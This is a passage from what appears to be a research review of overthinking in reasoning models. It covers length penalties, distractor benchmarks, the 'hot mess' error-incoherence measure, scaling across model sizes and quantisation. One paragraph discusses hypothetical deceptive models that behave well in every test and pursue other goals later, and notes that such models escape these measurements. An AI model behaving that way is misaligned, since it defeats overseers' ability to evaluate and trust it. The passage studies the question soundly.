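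The table gives accuracy on MMAU Test-mini, a set of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds. Ke-Omni-R is an existing model trained with rewards only for correctness and format.

| Training | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before this training | 68.6% | 65.2% | −3.4 points |
| Ke-Omni-R | 74.5% | 74.6% | +0.1 |
| CESAR without the length penalty | 75.0% | 76.5% | +1.5 |
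| CESAR | 73.7% | 77.1% | +3.4 |

Most of the improvement occurred without the length penalty. Accuracy rose steadily to 76.5% as the limit on reasoning increased. Adding the penalty raised it by 0.6 points, or six questions, which could be chance. The model did need less reasoning with the penalty, and its accuracy peaked at only 35 to 40 tokens. The benefit of reasoning looks larger in the last row partly because direct answers were less accurate with the penalty.

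Fan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to rewards that depend only on the outcome, but results in their own table weaken that explanation. Ke-Omni-R was trained with essentially that kind of reward, and reasoning no longer lowered its accuracy. With reasoning, it scored 9.4 points above the starting model, compared with 11.9 for CESAR. The additional rewards for the reasoning process and the rephrased training questions together account for another 1.9 points of CESAR's gain. A different team trained Ke-Omni-R, so its training may have differed in other ways too.

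CESAR shows that training can make reasoning raise a model's accuracy where it previously lowered it. But the researchers tested reasoning of up to 250 tokens, while Gema and colleagues used budgets of up to 16,384. A model that reasons well for 250 tokens might still get distracted after several thousand.

### Training models to find the useful material

Lee, Jo and colleagues built NoisyBench, a benchmark that adds irrelevant documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages to 11 existing tests. The tests cover answering questions from documents, reasoning, alignment (including social bias), and using software tools. The misleading passages, which resemble the question but don't help answer it, lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77.8 to 48.0.

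When the prompt included misleading passages, accuracy fell as answers got longer for every model and test in the length analysis. Without those passages, longer answers were more accurate on some tests and less accurate on others. But the analysis ranks five attempts at each question by length, and confusion could make an attempt both longer and more likely to be wrong. Misleading passages make confused attempts more common, so accuracy would fall more steeply with length even if length did no harm.

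They then trained three models with GRPO on questions that included distractors, using either an outcome reward alone or an outcome reward plus a second reward for picking out the useful information in the prompt and copying or paraphrasing it into a marked part of the reasoning. A second language model compared that text with a reference. The table gives average scores on NoisyBench with misleading passages.

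| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek's 8B model | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Outcome reward and reward for useful material | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-4B gained 8.8 points, 6.9 of them from the outcome reward alone. The 30B model gained only 0.7 points from the outcome reward and another 2.1 from the reward for useful material. As with the audio models, an outcome reward didn't prevent improvement, and it accounted for most of the gain in the two smaller models. The extra reward probably helps because it distinguishes an answer based on the right passage from one that just happens to be correct.

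The averages need careful reading because they are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores. DeepSeek's 8B model scored 0.8 on a retail customer service test, and outcome training raised this to 6.3. That change alone would have raised the average of its eleven scores from 6.3 to 16.9.

The experiment shows that training can make models more accurate when distractors are present. It doesn't show that the trained models can reason for longer without losing accuracy, because Lee, Jo and colleagues report how accuracy changes with reasoning length only for models without this training.

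Both cases suggest that the effect of longer reasoning depends on what a model has practised. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) supports this with small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Extra reasoning steps reduced their errors when the training data covered the target task well, but increased them when the data lacked parts of what the task required. These models are far simpler than a reasoning model, but the result offers one explanation for Grades Regression, where a few examples in the prompt supplied what the model was missing.

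### Results for models from 2026

There appears to be no published test of a 2026 model on Gema and colleagues' tasks, but other tests show how newer models respond to higher effort settings. Researchers choose the setting in advance, so these comparisons also avoid the objection that confusion causes both longer reasoning and wrong answers.

In *TuringSpace* (2026), models solve 125 interactive visual puzzles like the ones websites use to block bots. Moving from the lowest effort setting to the highest raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate by 45 points, to 74.4%. Two OpenAI models also improved, GPT-6 Sol by 24 points to 52.8% and GPT-6 Astra by 16 points to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate varied by only four points across all settings, with a best score of 33.6%. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, found steep gains for the Claude 5.5 models but not for the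 older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Higher effort still lowers accuracy in some cases. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer how a physical apparatus works from images. On the same 200 questions, Sol rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol also got worse on one type of apparatus, from 70% to 50%, though with only ten trials this could be chance. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words whose meaning depends on context. Accuracy dipped when effort was raised from high to maximum for Claude Opus 4.6, and when it was raised to high for two Gemini 3 models. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at extra-high effort (1 is perfect).

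A higher average can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) describes a model that solved 16 more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some it had solved at lower effort. According to the paper, this can happen by chance, because an agent doesn't always succeed twice at the same task. Repeating every task several times at both settings would distinguish chance failures from tasks on which extra effort lowers accuracy.

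Inverse scaling therefore isn't a general property of current models, and some improve a lot when they reason longer on difficult tasks. But none of these tests uses trivial questions with distractors that look relevant, the conditions under which the 2025 Claude models failed.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a test of a model trained with a length penalty on these tasks, either. Such a model might score better on Misleading Math simply because it stops reasoning before the distractors affect its answer. That would be useful in practice, but the failure could return whenever a hard question or a high effort setting made the model reason for longer.

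Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by training three copies of one reasoning model on the same questions, with no distractors. The first copy, the baseline, would get an outcome reward. The second would get the same reward with a length penalty, and the third would get the outcome reward plus a reward for using the relevant information. Each copy would need several training runs because results can vary with the random seed.

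The researchers would then test each copy both at the length it chooses and with preset budgets, from no reasoning to many thousands of tokens. If the penalised copy does better at its chosen length but declines as steeply as the first copy under larger budgets, the penalty has only kept it from reasoning at the lengths where it fails. If its accuracy also stays level under the larger budgets, and its traces are in fact longer there, the penalty has changed how it reasons. If only the third copy shows this second result, brevity was the wrong thing to train for.

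The test should include difficult questions that have the same distractors but require long reasoning. A copy that had only learned to answer immediately would fail these, even if it did well on the question about the apple and the orange.

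## Whether shorter reasoning makes errors more consistent

Shortening reasoning traces counts against the hot mess hypothesis only if it also makes the remaining errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent the errors were in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They did not train any of these models to be brief, so their results are only indirect evidence about the effect of shortening.

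### Splitting error into bias and variance

Each answer to a multiple-choice question is represented as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer, and the variance is the average squared distance between the model's answers and its average answer. The squared bias and the variance add up to the error, and error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error.

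Suppose a model is right in a share p of its attempts and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. Its average answer is then p on the right option and 1 − p on the wrong one, which gives:

squared bias = (1 − p)² + (1 − p)² = 2(1 − p)²

error = 2(1 − p)

variance = error − squared bias = 2p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = 2p(1 − p) ÷ 2(1 − p) = p

On a question like this, error-incoherence equals accuracy. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 0.2 and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8, although both split their answers 80 to 20 and have the same variance, 0.32. Other measures give both models the same score. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, which gives 0.36 for both models.

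For multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on the logarithms of the probabilities. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, showed that this version is more abrupt. When each answer is a single letter, error-incoherence is close to 1 whenever the correct option is the model's most common answer, however rarely the model departs from it. In the example with one wrong option, the two versions compare as follows:

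| Share of attempts that are right | Squared error | Logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | about 1 |
| 80% | 0.80 | about 1 |

Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across a set of questions by the total error. A question the model always gets right adds nothing to either total, and one it always gets wrong in the same way adds only to the error. Better accuracy can therefore raise or lower the ratio. It rises when the model starts to solve some of the time questions it used to miss every time. It falls when the model stops making occasional mistakes on questions it mostly solves, because the questions it always misses then make up more of the error.

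### Longer traces, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question and, in one comparison, sorted the questions by the model's average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on the science test GPQA, and with the number of actions on SWE-bench, where models fix real software problems and unit tests check the result. In the Qwen3 family, the rise on GPQA was nearly identical for every model size, even though the larger models were more accurate.

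Questions that lead to long reasoning are also harder, and a model that can't solve a question may guess. Random guessing among four options scores about 0.93 on the logarithmic version, so hard questions would raise the score even if length had no effect. Hägele and colleagues call this result perhaps unsurprising.

The link with length doesn't depend on how they define the ratio, though. For open-ended safety questions, they converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how widely the vectors spread, which doesn't require a correct answer. With few exceptions, the spread grew with the average length of the reasoning.

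Their other comparison splits the attempts at each question at the median length, or at the median number of actions for SWE-bench. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This largely addresses the worry about accuracy, because if two groups have about the same total error, the one with higher error-incoherence has more variance.

It still doesn't show that longer reasoning makes the answers vary more. Suppose a test has two questions, each with two plausible answers. In clear attempts, the model writes little and always gives the same answer, which is right on question A and wrong on question B. In confused attempts, it writes a lot and is equally likely to give either answer.

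| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clear attempts | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Long, confused attempts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

As in the reported pattern, the longer half of the attempts is as accurate as the shorter half, and its errors are much less consistent. But ending the confused attempts sooner would still leave the model choosing between the same two answers.

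The questions themselves could also produce the pattern. A short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more, whichever model writes it. Hägele and colleagues did not test any mechanism, so their experiments can't distinguish these explanations from the one they favour, in which small deviations add up over a long trace.

They briefly examined rechecking by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" relative to the length of the trace. Questions with a higher rate of "Wait" had more incoherent errors on MMLU, but there was no clear relation on GPQA. Rechecking, which many shortening methods remove, is therefore not reliably linked to incoherent errors.

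### Longer reasoning on request

Setting the amount of reasoning in advance keeps confused attempts from being concentrated in the long group. Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA, using the low, medium and high reasoning settings of OpenAI's models and budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the gap between naturally short and long attempts.

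Larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent for most of the models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if length itself made errors less consistent. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives the model more room to backtrack and correct itself, but they couldn't check this because the companies don't publish how their budgets work. The change in accuracy may also account for some of the effect. The result gives no reason to expect that less reasoning would make errors more consistent.

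A length penalty changes the model's weights and a token budget doesn't, so the two could have different effects. In the closest evidence on training, Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models trained to reason more briefly often became less consistent, but this finding covers right answers as well as wrong ones.

One experiment that forced models to reason for longer seems to contradict the budget result. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used three of DeepSeek's small reasoning models. Whenever a model was about to end its reasoning, they removed the closing marker and added the word "Wait". In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. For the 1.5B model, they also sampled several answers after each extension and measured their entropy, which is higher when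 answers are more spread out. The entropy rose gently at first and then steeply.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple formula. They treat the model's answers as a bell curve whose centre lies at a distance d from the best answer, and the reward as another bell curve around the best answer. The expected reward is then highest when:

variance of the answers + variance of the reward curve = d²

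If the model's average answer is a distance d = 2 from the right one and the reward curve has a variance of 1, expected reward is highest when the answers have a variance of 3. Some scatter helps a model that is consistently off target, because more of its answers land near the right one. Scatter beyond the best variance mostly moves answers further away. On this account, the early gain in accuracy comes from luck rather than better reasoning. The formula is only an analogy, since a nearly correct answer to a mathematics problem gets no reward.

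The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary overthinking, because adding "Wait" pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped. Hägele and colleagues make the same objection. Ghosal and colleagues also sampled several answers from the same trace, so their entropy measures how much answers vary after one piece of reasoning, whereas error-incoherence compares separate attempts. The result is a good reason not to force a model to continue, but it doesn't show that shortening its normal reasoning would make separate attempts agree.

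### Combining several attempts

Ensembling, which means combining several attempts into one answer, makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance are equal for a single attempt, error-incoherence falls from 0.5 for that attempt to 0.2 for an average of four and 0.03 for an average of 32.

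Shorter traces could help here indirectly, by leaving enough tokens for repeated attempts. A model that uses 60% fewer tokens can answer a question two and a half times with the tokens it used to need for one attempt. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, Ghosal and colleagues got up to 22% higher accuracy from a majority vote among independent attempts than from a single prolonged trace. But the prolonged trace is a weak comparison, because forcing the model to continue had already lowered its accuracy.

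Majority voting helps only if the attempts differ and the most common answer is right. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The one with twice as much variety in its correct solutions gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate and its errors more consistent, because the misconception was often the most common answer.

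Ensembling is also impractical for many agents because they take actions, such as deleting a database, that can't be repeated and averaged like 32 answers to an exam question.

### What changes with model size

Hägele and colleagues also asked whether larger models make more consistent errors. They tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, using the length of the largest model's reasoning as a proxy for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size because bias fell faster than variance, although the trend was noisy.

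Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the Gemma 3 models' error-incoherence fell with size in the other four groups of questions, and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

Graham and colleagues re-measured the same data on the hardest fifth of MMLU in four other ways:

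- the entropy of the model's answers to a question
- how often two answers to the same question differ
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in all three families, and the result was the same on GPQA. A hypothetical example shows how all four can fall while error-incoherence rises. Two models each answer ten questions ten times.

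| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always missed in the same way | 6 | 1 |
| Other questions | 4, each right in 6 of 10 attempts | 9, each right in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 76 | 19 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 16 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence (logarithmic version) | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The larger model changes its answer less often and makes a quarter as many mistakes. Its error-incoherence is still more than twice as high, because slips make up a larger share of its few mistakes.

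The reanalysis is evidence, at least on these tests, against the hot mess hypothesis's broader claim that more capable models behave less coherently overall. It leaves open the narrower claim that when a capable model fails on a hard question, the failure is more likely to be a slip than a consistent mistake.

In a synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. However, each transformer always chose its most probable next token, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one task. The critical post adds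 that the smallest transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, so their errors are little evidence of whether a capable model would pursue a wrong goal.

### Disputes over what the measure shows

According to the same post, error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense, since a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent. One member of the team agreed in a reply that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team later replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". They also narrowed the abstract's claim that models become more incoherent the longer they reason, so that it now covers only the models' failures.

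Another objection is that the paper assumes there are no deceptive models, which would behave well during tests and pursue other goals later. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the team member who first proposed the hypothesis, replied that such a model would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true of failures that appear in tests, but a model that behaves well in every test adds no bias to the results, so these experiments can't show how common such models are.

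The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. One source of bias is training that rewards the wrong thing, and Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful problem of this kind. If a training objective is badly specified, they expect this bias to become the main source of error as models improve and the other sources shrink. Their results therefore can't show how often training will give a model a wrong goal.

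Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post accompanying the paper, which the team had written more hastily than the paper itself, and the team revised it. He described the relationship with model size as complex but defended the relationship with reasoning length as extremely robust. The critical post largely accepts the finding about length and objects mainly to the results on size and the team's conclusions about future systems.

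Graham and colleagues also tested 16 chat models on 175 short questions with clear or high-stakes answers, asking each question 20 times. The models rarely contradicted themselves, holding on average the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 means no contradiction. But the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to low wherever a model offered it and avoided difficult problems, so the test doesn't cover the conditions under which Hägele and colleagues found inconsistent errors.

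### Measuring errors before and after length training

No one seems to have published a measurement of error-incoherence before and after training for shorter reasoning. Some of the necessary data probably exists already. *Leash* (2025), which describes a length penalty that adjusts during training, reports 16 samples for each AIME question at successive stages. It analyses how long the responses are and how often they use words for planning, summarising and rethinking. The same samples could show whether the wrong answers became more alike as the traces shrank, though 16 may be too few, since Hägele and colleagues found that their estimates settled only at about 30 samples per question.

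A proper test would train several copies of one model on the same questions, half the copies with only an outcome reward and half with an added length penalty. The copies without a penalty are necessary because training after the base-model stage can itself make a model's answers more alike, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found. Researchers would then test every copy on new problems, including some hard enough that every copy often fails, and collect at least 30 answers per problem.

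Researchers should report squared bias and variance separately, because error-incoherence can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose a model is right in 40% of its attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the rest. If training for brevity makes it give that wrong answer every time, error-incoherence falls from 0.4 to 0, but the error rises from 1.2 to 2. This could happen if a shortened model falls back on its first guess, such as DeepSeek-R1's guess that "strawberry" contains two r's.

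The most informative questions are those on which the copies without a penalty write the most and vary the most in their answers. If the penalised copies write much less on these questions but their wrong answers vary just as widely, the penalty has shortened the text without reducing the uncertainty. If their variance falls and their bias doesn't rise, the extra reasoning was a source of the inconsistency, and removing it would count against the claim that inconsistent errors come with capability.

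## Overthinking across model sizes and generations

If overthinking grows with capability, developers could train it out of one model and find more of it in the next. The clearest evidence on whether it does comes from families of models trained the same way at several sizes.

### How much reasoning adds at each size

Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested eight Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. Users can turn long reasoning on or off in these models, so the researchers could measure what it adds at each size. The table covers seven of the models, and each cell gives accuracy without and with reasoning, then the average number of words per response with reasoning on. One date question asks for the date 10 years and 1 month after February 1068. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

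| Model | First-grade arithmetic | Date arithmetic | GSM8K | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 87.7% → 97.4%, 174 words | 5.0% → 35.4%, 369 words | 50.8% → 74.8%, 582 words | 1.5% → 1.5%, 244 words |
| 1.7B | 94.9% → 99.5%, 182 | 56.3% → 85.8%, 805 | 65.3% → 87.0%, 555 | 2.3% → 2.8%, 415 |
| 4B | 99.5% → 100%, 223 | 91.7% → 97.1%, 989 | 76.0% → 91.8%, 786 | 5.3% → 5.8%, 570 |
| 8B | 97.4% → 99.0%, 338 | 86.4% → 90.0%, 1,386 | 80.0% → 92.0%, 818 | 3.8% → 4.0%, 659 |
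| 14B | 96.9% → 98.5%, 274 | 92.6% → 94.4%, 915 | 74.3% → 93.5%, 781 | 5.5% → 7.3%, 794 |
| 32B | 94.9% → 100%, 290 | 100% → 100%, 1,004 | 65.3% → 92.3%, 764 | 8.8% → 7.3%, 976 |
| 235B | 97.4% → 100%, 320 | 95.9% → 99.4%, 261 | 74.8% → 91.5%, 1,022 | 12.8% → 15.0%, 1,090 |

On date arithmetic, reasoning raised accuracy by about 30 points in the two smallest models and by 5 in the 4B model. The 32B model answered every question correctly without reasoning, writing 63 words per question, but wrote about 1,000 with reasoning on. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning stops helping on simple tasks above roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. On this task, larger models waste more words mainly because reasoning improves their accuracy less.

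Responses also grew with model size on some tasks, from 174 words to 320 on first-grade arithmetic and more than fourfold on SimpleQA. Reasoning never raised SimpleQA accuracy by more than about two points. But the models got most of the SimpleQA questions wrong both with and without reasoning, so much of that text isn't overthinking in the strict sense. It is closer to DeepSeek-R1's long traces on problems with a missing number.

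GSM8K doesn't fit the threshold. In models with 4 billion parameters or more, reasoning still added 12 to 27 points, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking with size. This may be partly because the larger models did surprisingly badly without reasoning, with the 32B model scoring 65.3%, well below the 8B model's 80.0%. Either way, the size at which reasoning stops helping depends on the task, even among school-level questions.

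The Qwen3 models differ in training as well as size. Alibaba trained the two largest models in the table with reinforcement learning and the smaller ones mostly on the output of larger models. This may explain some of the differences between rows.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how models lost correct answers by continuing to reason. They used harder date questions, which give the interval in days (for example, 3,674 days after 26 February 1068), and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro divide the traces into parts that each propose an answer. The 235B model scored 52.9% with full reasoning, but would have scored 63.3% if it had stopped after the eighth part. For the 32B model, the same comparison gave 83.8% and 84.8%. The larger model kept proposing new answers and often abandoned a correct one, whereas the 32B model mostly rechecked the answer it had.

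The eighth part was chosen after the results were known, so the ten-point gain is an optimistic estimate. Another rule, which needs no answer key, stops the model after two rechecks in a row. With this rule, the 235B model scored 62.2% using half the words, but the 32B model's score fell to 68.9%.

Even the 4B model beat the 235B model on these questions, with 59.7%. So although harmful overthinking seems to grow with size here, the result gives little support to the idea that ability causes it. It does show that two models from one family can fail in different ways.

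### Why a stronger model needs fewer steps

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, measured how many steps give the highest accuracy. They tested ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which don't reason at length, on the hardest level of MATH. For each question, they generated 60 solutions of widely varying length. The best length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5B model to 4 for the 72B model. The 72B model was up to 40 points less accurate with very long solutions than with solutions of the best length. Each model answered only 30 questions, so the exact step counts are uncertain.

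Their explanation is a trade-off. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also adds more places to go wrong. They tested this on small transformers that add up long rows of numbers, doing one or several additions per step. With 24 additions, solutions in 5 steps were right 96% of the time and solutions in 24 steps only 68%. In their simplest mathematical version, accuracy is proportional to

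[(1 − s) × (1 − T ÷ (N × M))]^N

where T is the number of operations in the problem, N is the number of steps, M is the capability of the model (roughly, how many operations it can handle in one step), and s is the chance of setting a step up wrongly. The fraction T ÷ (N × M) is the chance of a mistake within a step. For a given problem, accuracy is highest when that chance has a particular value, which depends only on s. A model with twice the capability reaches the same value with steps twice as large, so its best solution has half as many steps. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best length that falls with capability, from a different model of what each step does.

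Wu and colleagues add that reinforcement learning moves models towards the best length. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems with GRPO and an outcome reward, its answers became shorter as accuracy rose. A small transformer started with a mixture of lengths for the 24 additions and converged on 5 steps. If they are right, overthinking should decrease as models improve, even without a length penalty.

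That seems to contradict both the long traces of the large Qwen3 models and the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also states that reinforcement learning tends to lengthen reasoning. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the theory by Wu and colleagues treats reflection, verification and backtracking as further ways of splitting up a problem, rather than modeling rechecking separately. It therefore describes how finely a model should divide its work, and covers little of what the model does once the work is finished.

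An outcome reward moves a model towards the best length only where other lengths lower accuracy, so it does little to reduce rechecks that don't change the answer. A stronger model could therefore need fewer steps to solve a problem and still add the same long series of checks.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length* also found that, in mathematics and programming, the share of correct answers peaked at an intermediate length. But the model's most common answer to a question kept getting more accurate with length, even where the share of correct answers had levelled off or fallen. Beyond the peak, the model's answers to the same question therefore seem to have varied more, even as the most common one improved. That fits the part of the hot mess hypothesis about reasoning length, though not the part about capability.

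### Other families of models

The open Olmo 3 family supports the prediction that stronger models write less. *When2Think* (2026) compares the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems. The 32B models were more accurate and used fewer tokens. At both sizes, models trained with reinforcement learning wrote more than models with only supervised fine-tuning, so length also depended on the training stage.

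The paper calls the smaller models' behaviour "capability-induced overthinking", which implies that the extra tokens were unnecessary. But it also suggests, to explain a similar gap between 1.5B and 7B models, that small models need longer reasoning chains to make up for limited capacity. Reasoning that a model needs isn't overthinking, and token counts alone don't show whether the extra reasoning was needed.

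*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports evidence for the opposite trend in 31 models without long reasoning. On 115 of 1,485 questions, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with 70 billion or more. The large models wrote 202 tokens per answer on those questions, compared with 127 for the small ones. When Hakim told seven of the models to be brief, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

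Hakim concludes that long answers lead large models into errors, but the way the questions were selected weakens this conclusion. If a model's success on a question depends partly on the prompt's wording, and questions are picked because large models failed them under one prompt, those models will score higher on them under almost any other. The same effect would explain the slight drop in the small models' scores. Running the brevity prompt on all 1,485 questions would have removed the problem. Hakim also reports that brevity put the large models ahead on two of the five tests, but those tests supplied only 13 and 11 of the selected questions. The larger models did better on 715 questions, more than six times the 115 that were selected.

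### Two recipes, one need for reasoning

Training can change how much of a model's reasoning is redundant even when the need for reasoning stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and QwQ-32B (32 billion) were both trained using reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Yet *How Much Thinking is Enough?* reports a higher rate of redundant steps on MATH500 for the smaller model, 91.0% against 69.0%.

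The difference comes from the steps the models write after they can already answer correctly. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 could first answer correctly after 7.7 steps on average, and QwQ-32B after 7.2. But DeepSeek-R1's correct traces had 21.3 steps and QwQ-32B's had 46.1, so QwQ-32B wrote nearly three times as many steps after that point.

DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so by that measure these two models are close to equal in size. That makes size an even less likely explanation. The obvious candidate is a difference in training, though we can't tell from this comparison which difference it is. The 7B model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had less redundancy than either, at 61.3%, so ranking the three by size would not predict their ranking by redundancy.

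### Damaged models reason for longer

Quantisation can lower a model's ability without changing its training. It stores the finished model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested several quantisation methods on QwQ-32B and on four models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

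Mild quantisation changed little. Severe quantisation made the models both less accurate and more long-winded. The worst case was DeepSeek's 1.5B model with weights of 3 bits:

| DeepSeek's 1.5B model on MATH500 | Accuracy | Tokens | Errors after reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 85.6% | 5,200 | 19 of 72 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ method | 71.6% | 6,800 | 39 |
| 3 bits, AWQ method | 47.0% | 23,400 | 139 of 265 |

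The last column counts failed traces in which the model reached the correct solution but didn't commit to it. GPT-5 sorted the failures by cause and agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. In some of these traces the model never gave a final answer, so the category includes endless reasoning as well as switching to a wrong answer. Across 28 combinations of model and method, larger losses of accuracy tended to come with longer traces (a correlation of −0.73). Larger models lost less accuracy. The 14B model lost only 4 points on average with the AWQ method, which sharply reduced the accuracy of the 1.5B model.

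Lotfi and colleagues then compared the original and quantised models token by token. Rounding hardly changed the probabilities of numbers and mathematical symbols. It had the most effect where the original model was unsure what to write next, and there the quantised model often wrote "Wait", "But" or "Alternatively". When the researchers lowered the probability of 50 such words, traces became 12% to 23% shorter on average. In the worst case, errors after a correct answer fell by up to 58% and accuracy rose by up to 14.2 points. Lowering the probability of 50 random tokens had no consistent effect.

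These results count against a simple rule that more intelligent models overthink more, because the damaged models were less intelligent and overthought far more. The results also show that random disturbance can produce hesitation, much as Hägele and colleagues attribute incoherent errors to small deviations. Here, however, the deviations came from rounding, and stronger models were less affected by them.

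The quantisation experiment shows that overthinking can rise as ability falls, but it doesn't show how overthinking varies between unquantised models of different ability. This is because a small model learned when to stop with the weights it has, whereas quantisation disrupts that learned behaviour after training.

### Tokens per task in commercial models

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs commercial models on a collection of tests called the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates output tokens per task by dividing a model's total output tokens by the number of tasks. The next table compares four models from 2026 with earlier ones. The Sonnet 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*, the Fable 5.1 figures from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6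 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The last row comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and uses OpenAI's own test of long professional projects.

| Newer model | Earlier model | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 → 53, Intelligence Index | about 40% more |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 62 → 66, Intelligence Index | about 70% more |
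| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 → 62, Coding Agent Index | about two thirds fewer |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 6.2 points higher, GDPval v2 | 22% fewer |

All four newer models scored higher, but Anthropic's used more tokens and OpenAI's used fewer, so greater capability doesn't necessarily raise or lower token use. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on the Intelligence Index, but Fable 5.1 used 78,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000.

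GPT-6 Astra's brevity may reflect underthinking on some tasks. On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work, it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its rating was about 45 points lower. It also scored 68% on DeepSWE, a software test, compared with 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it improved on most other tests.

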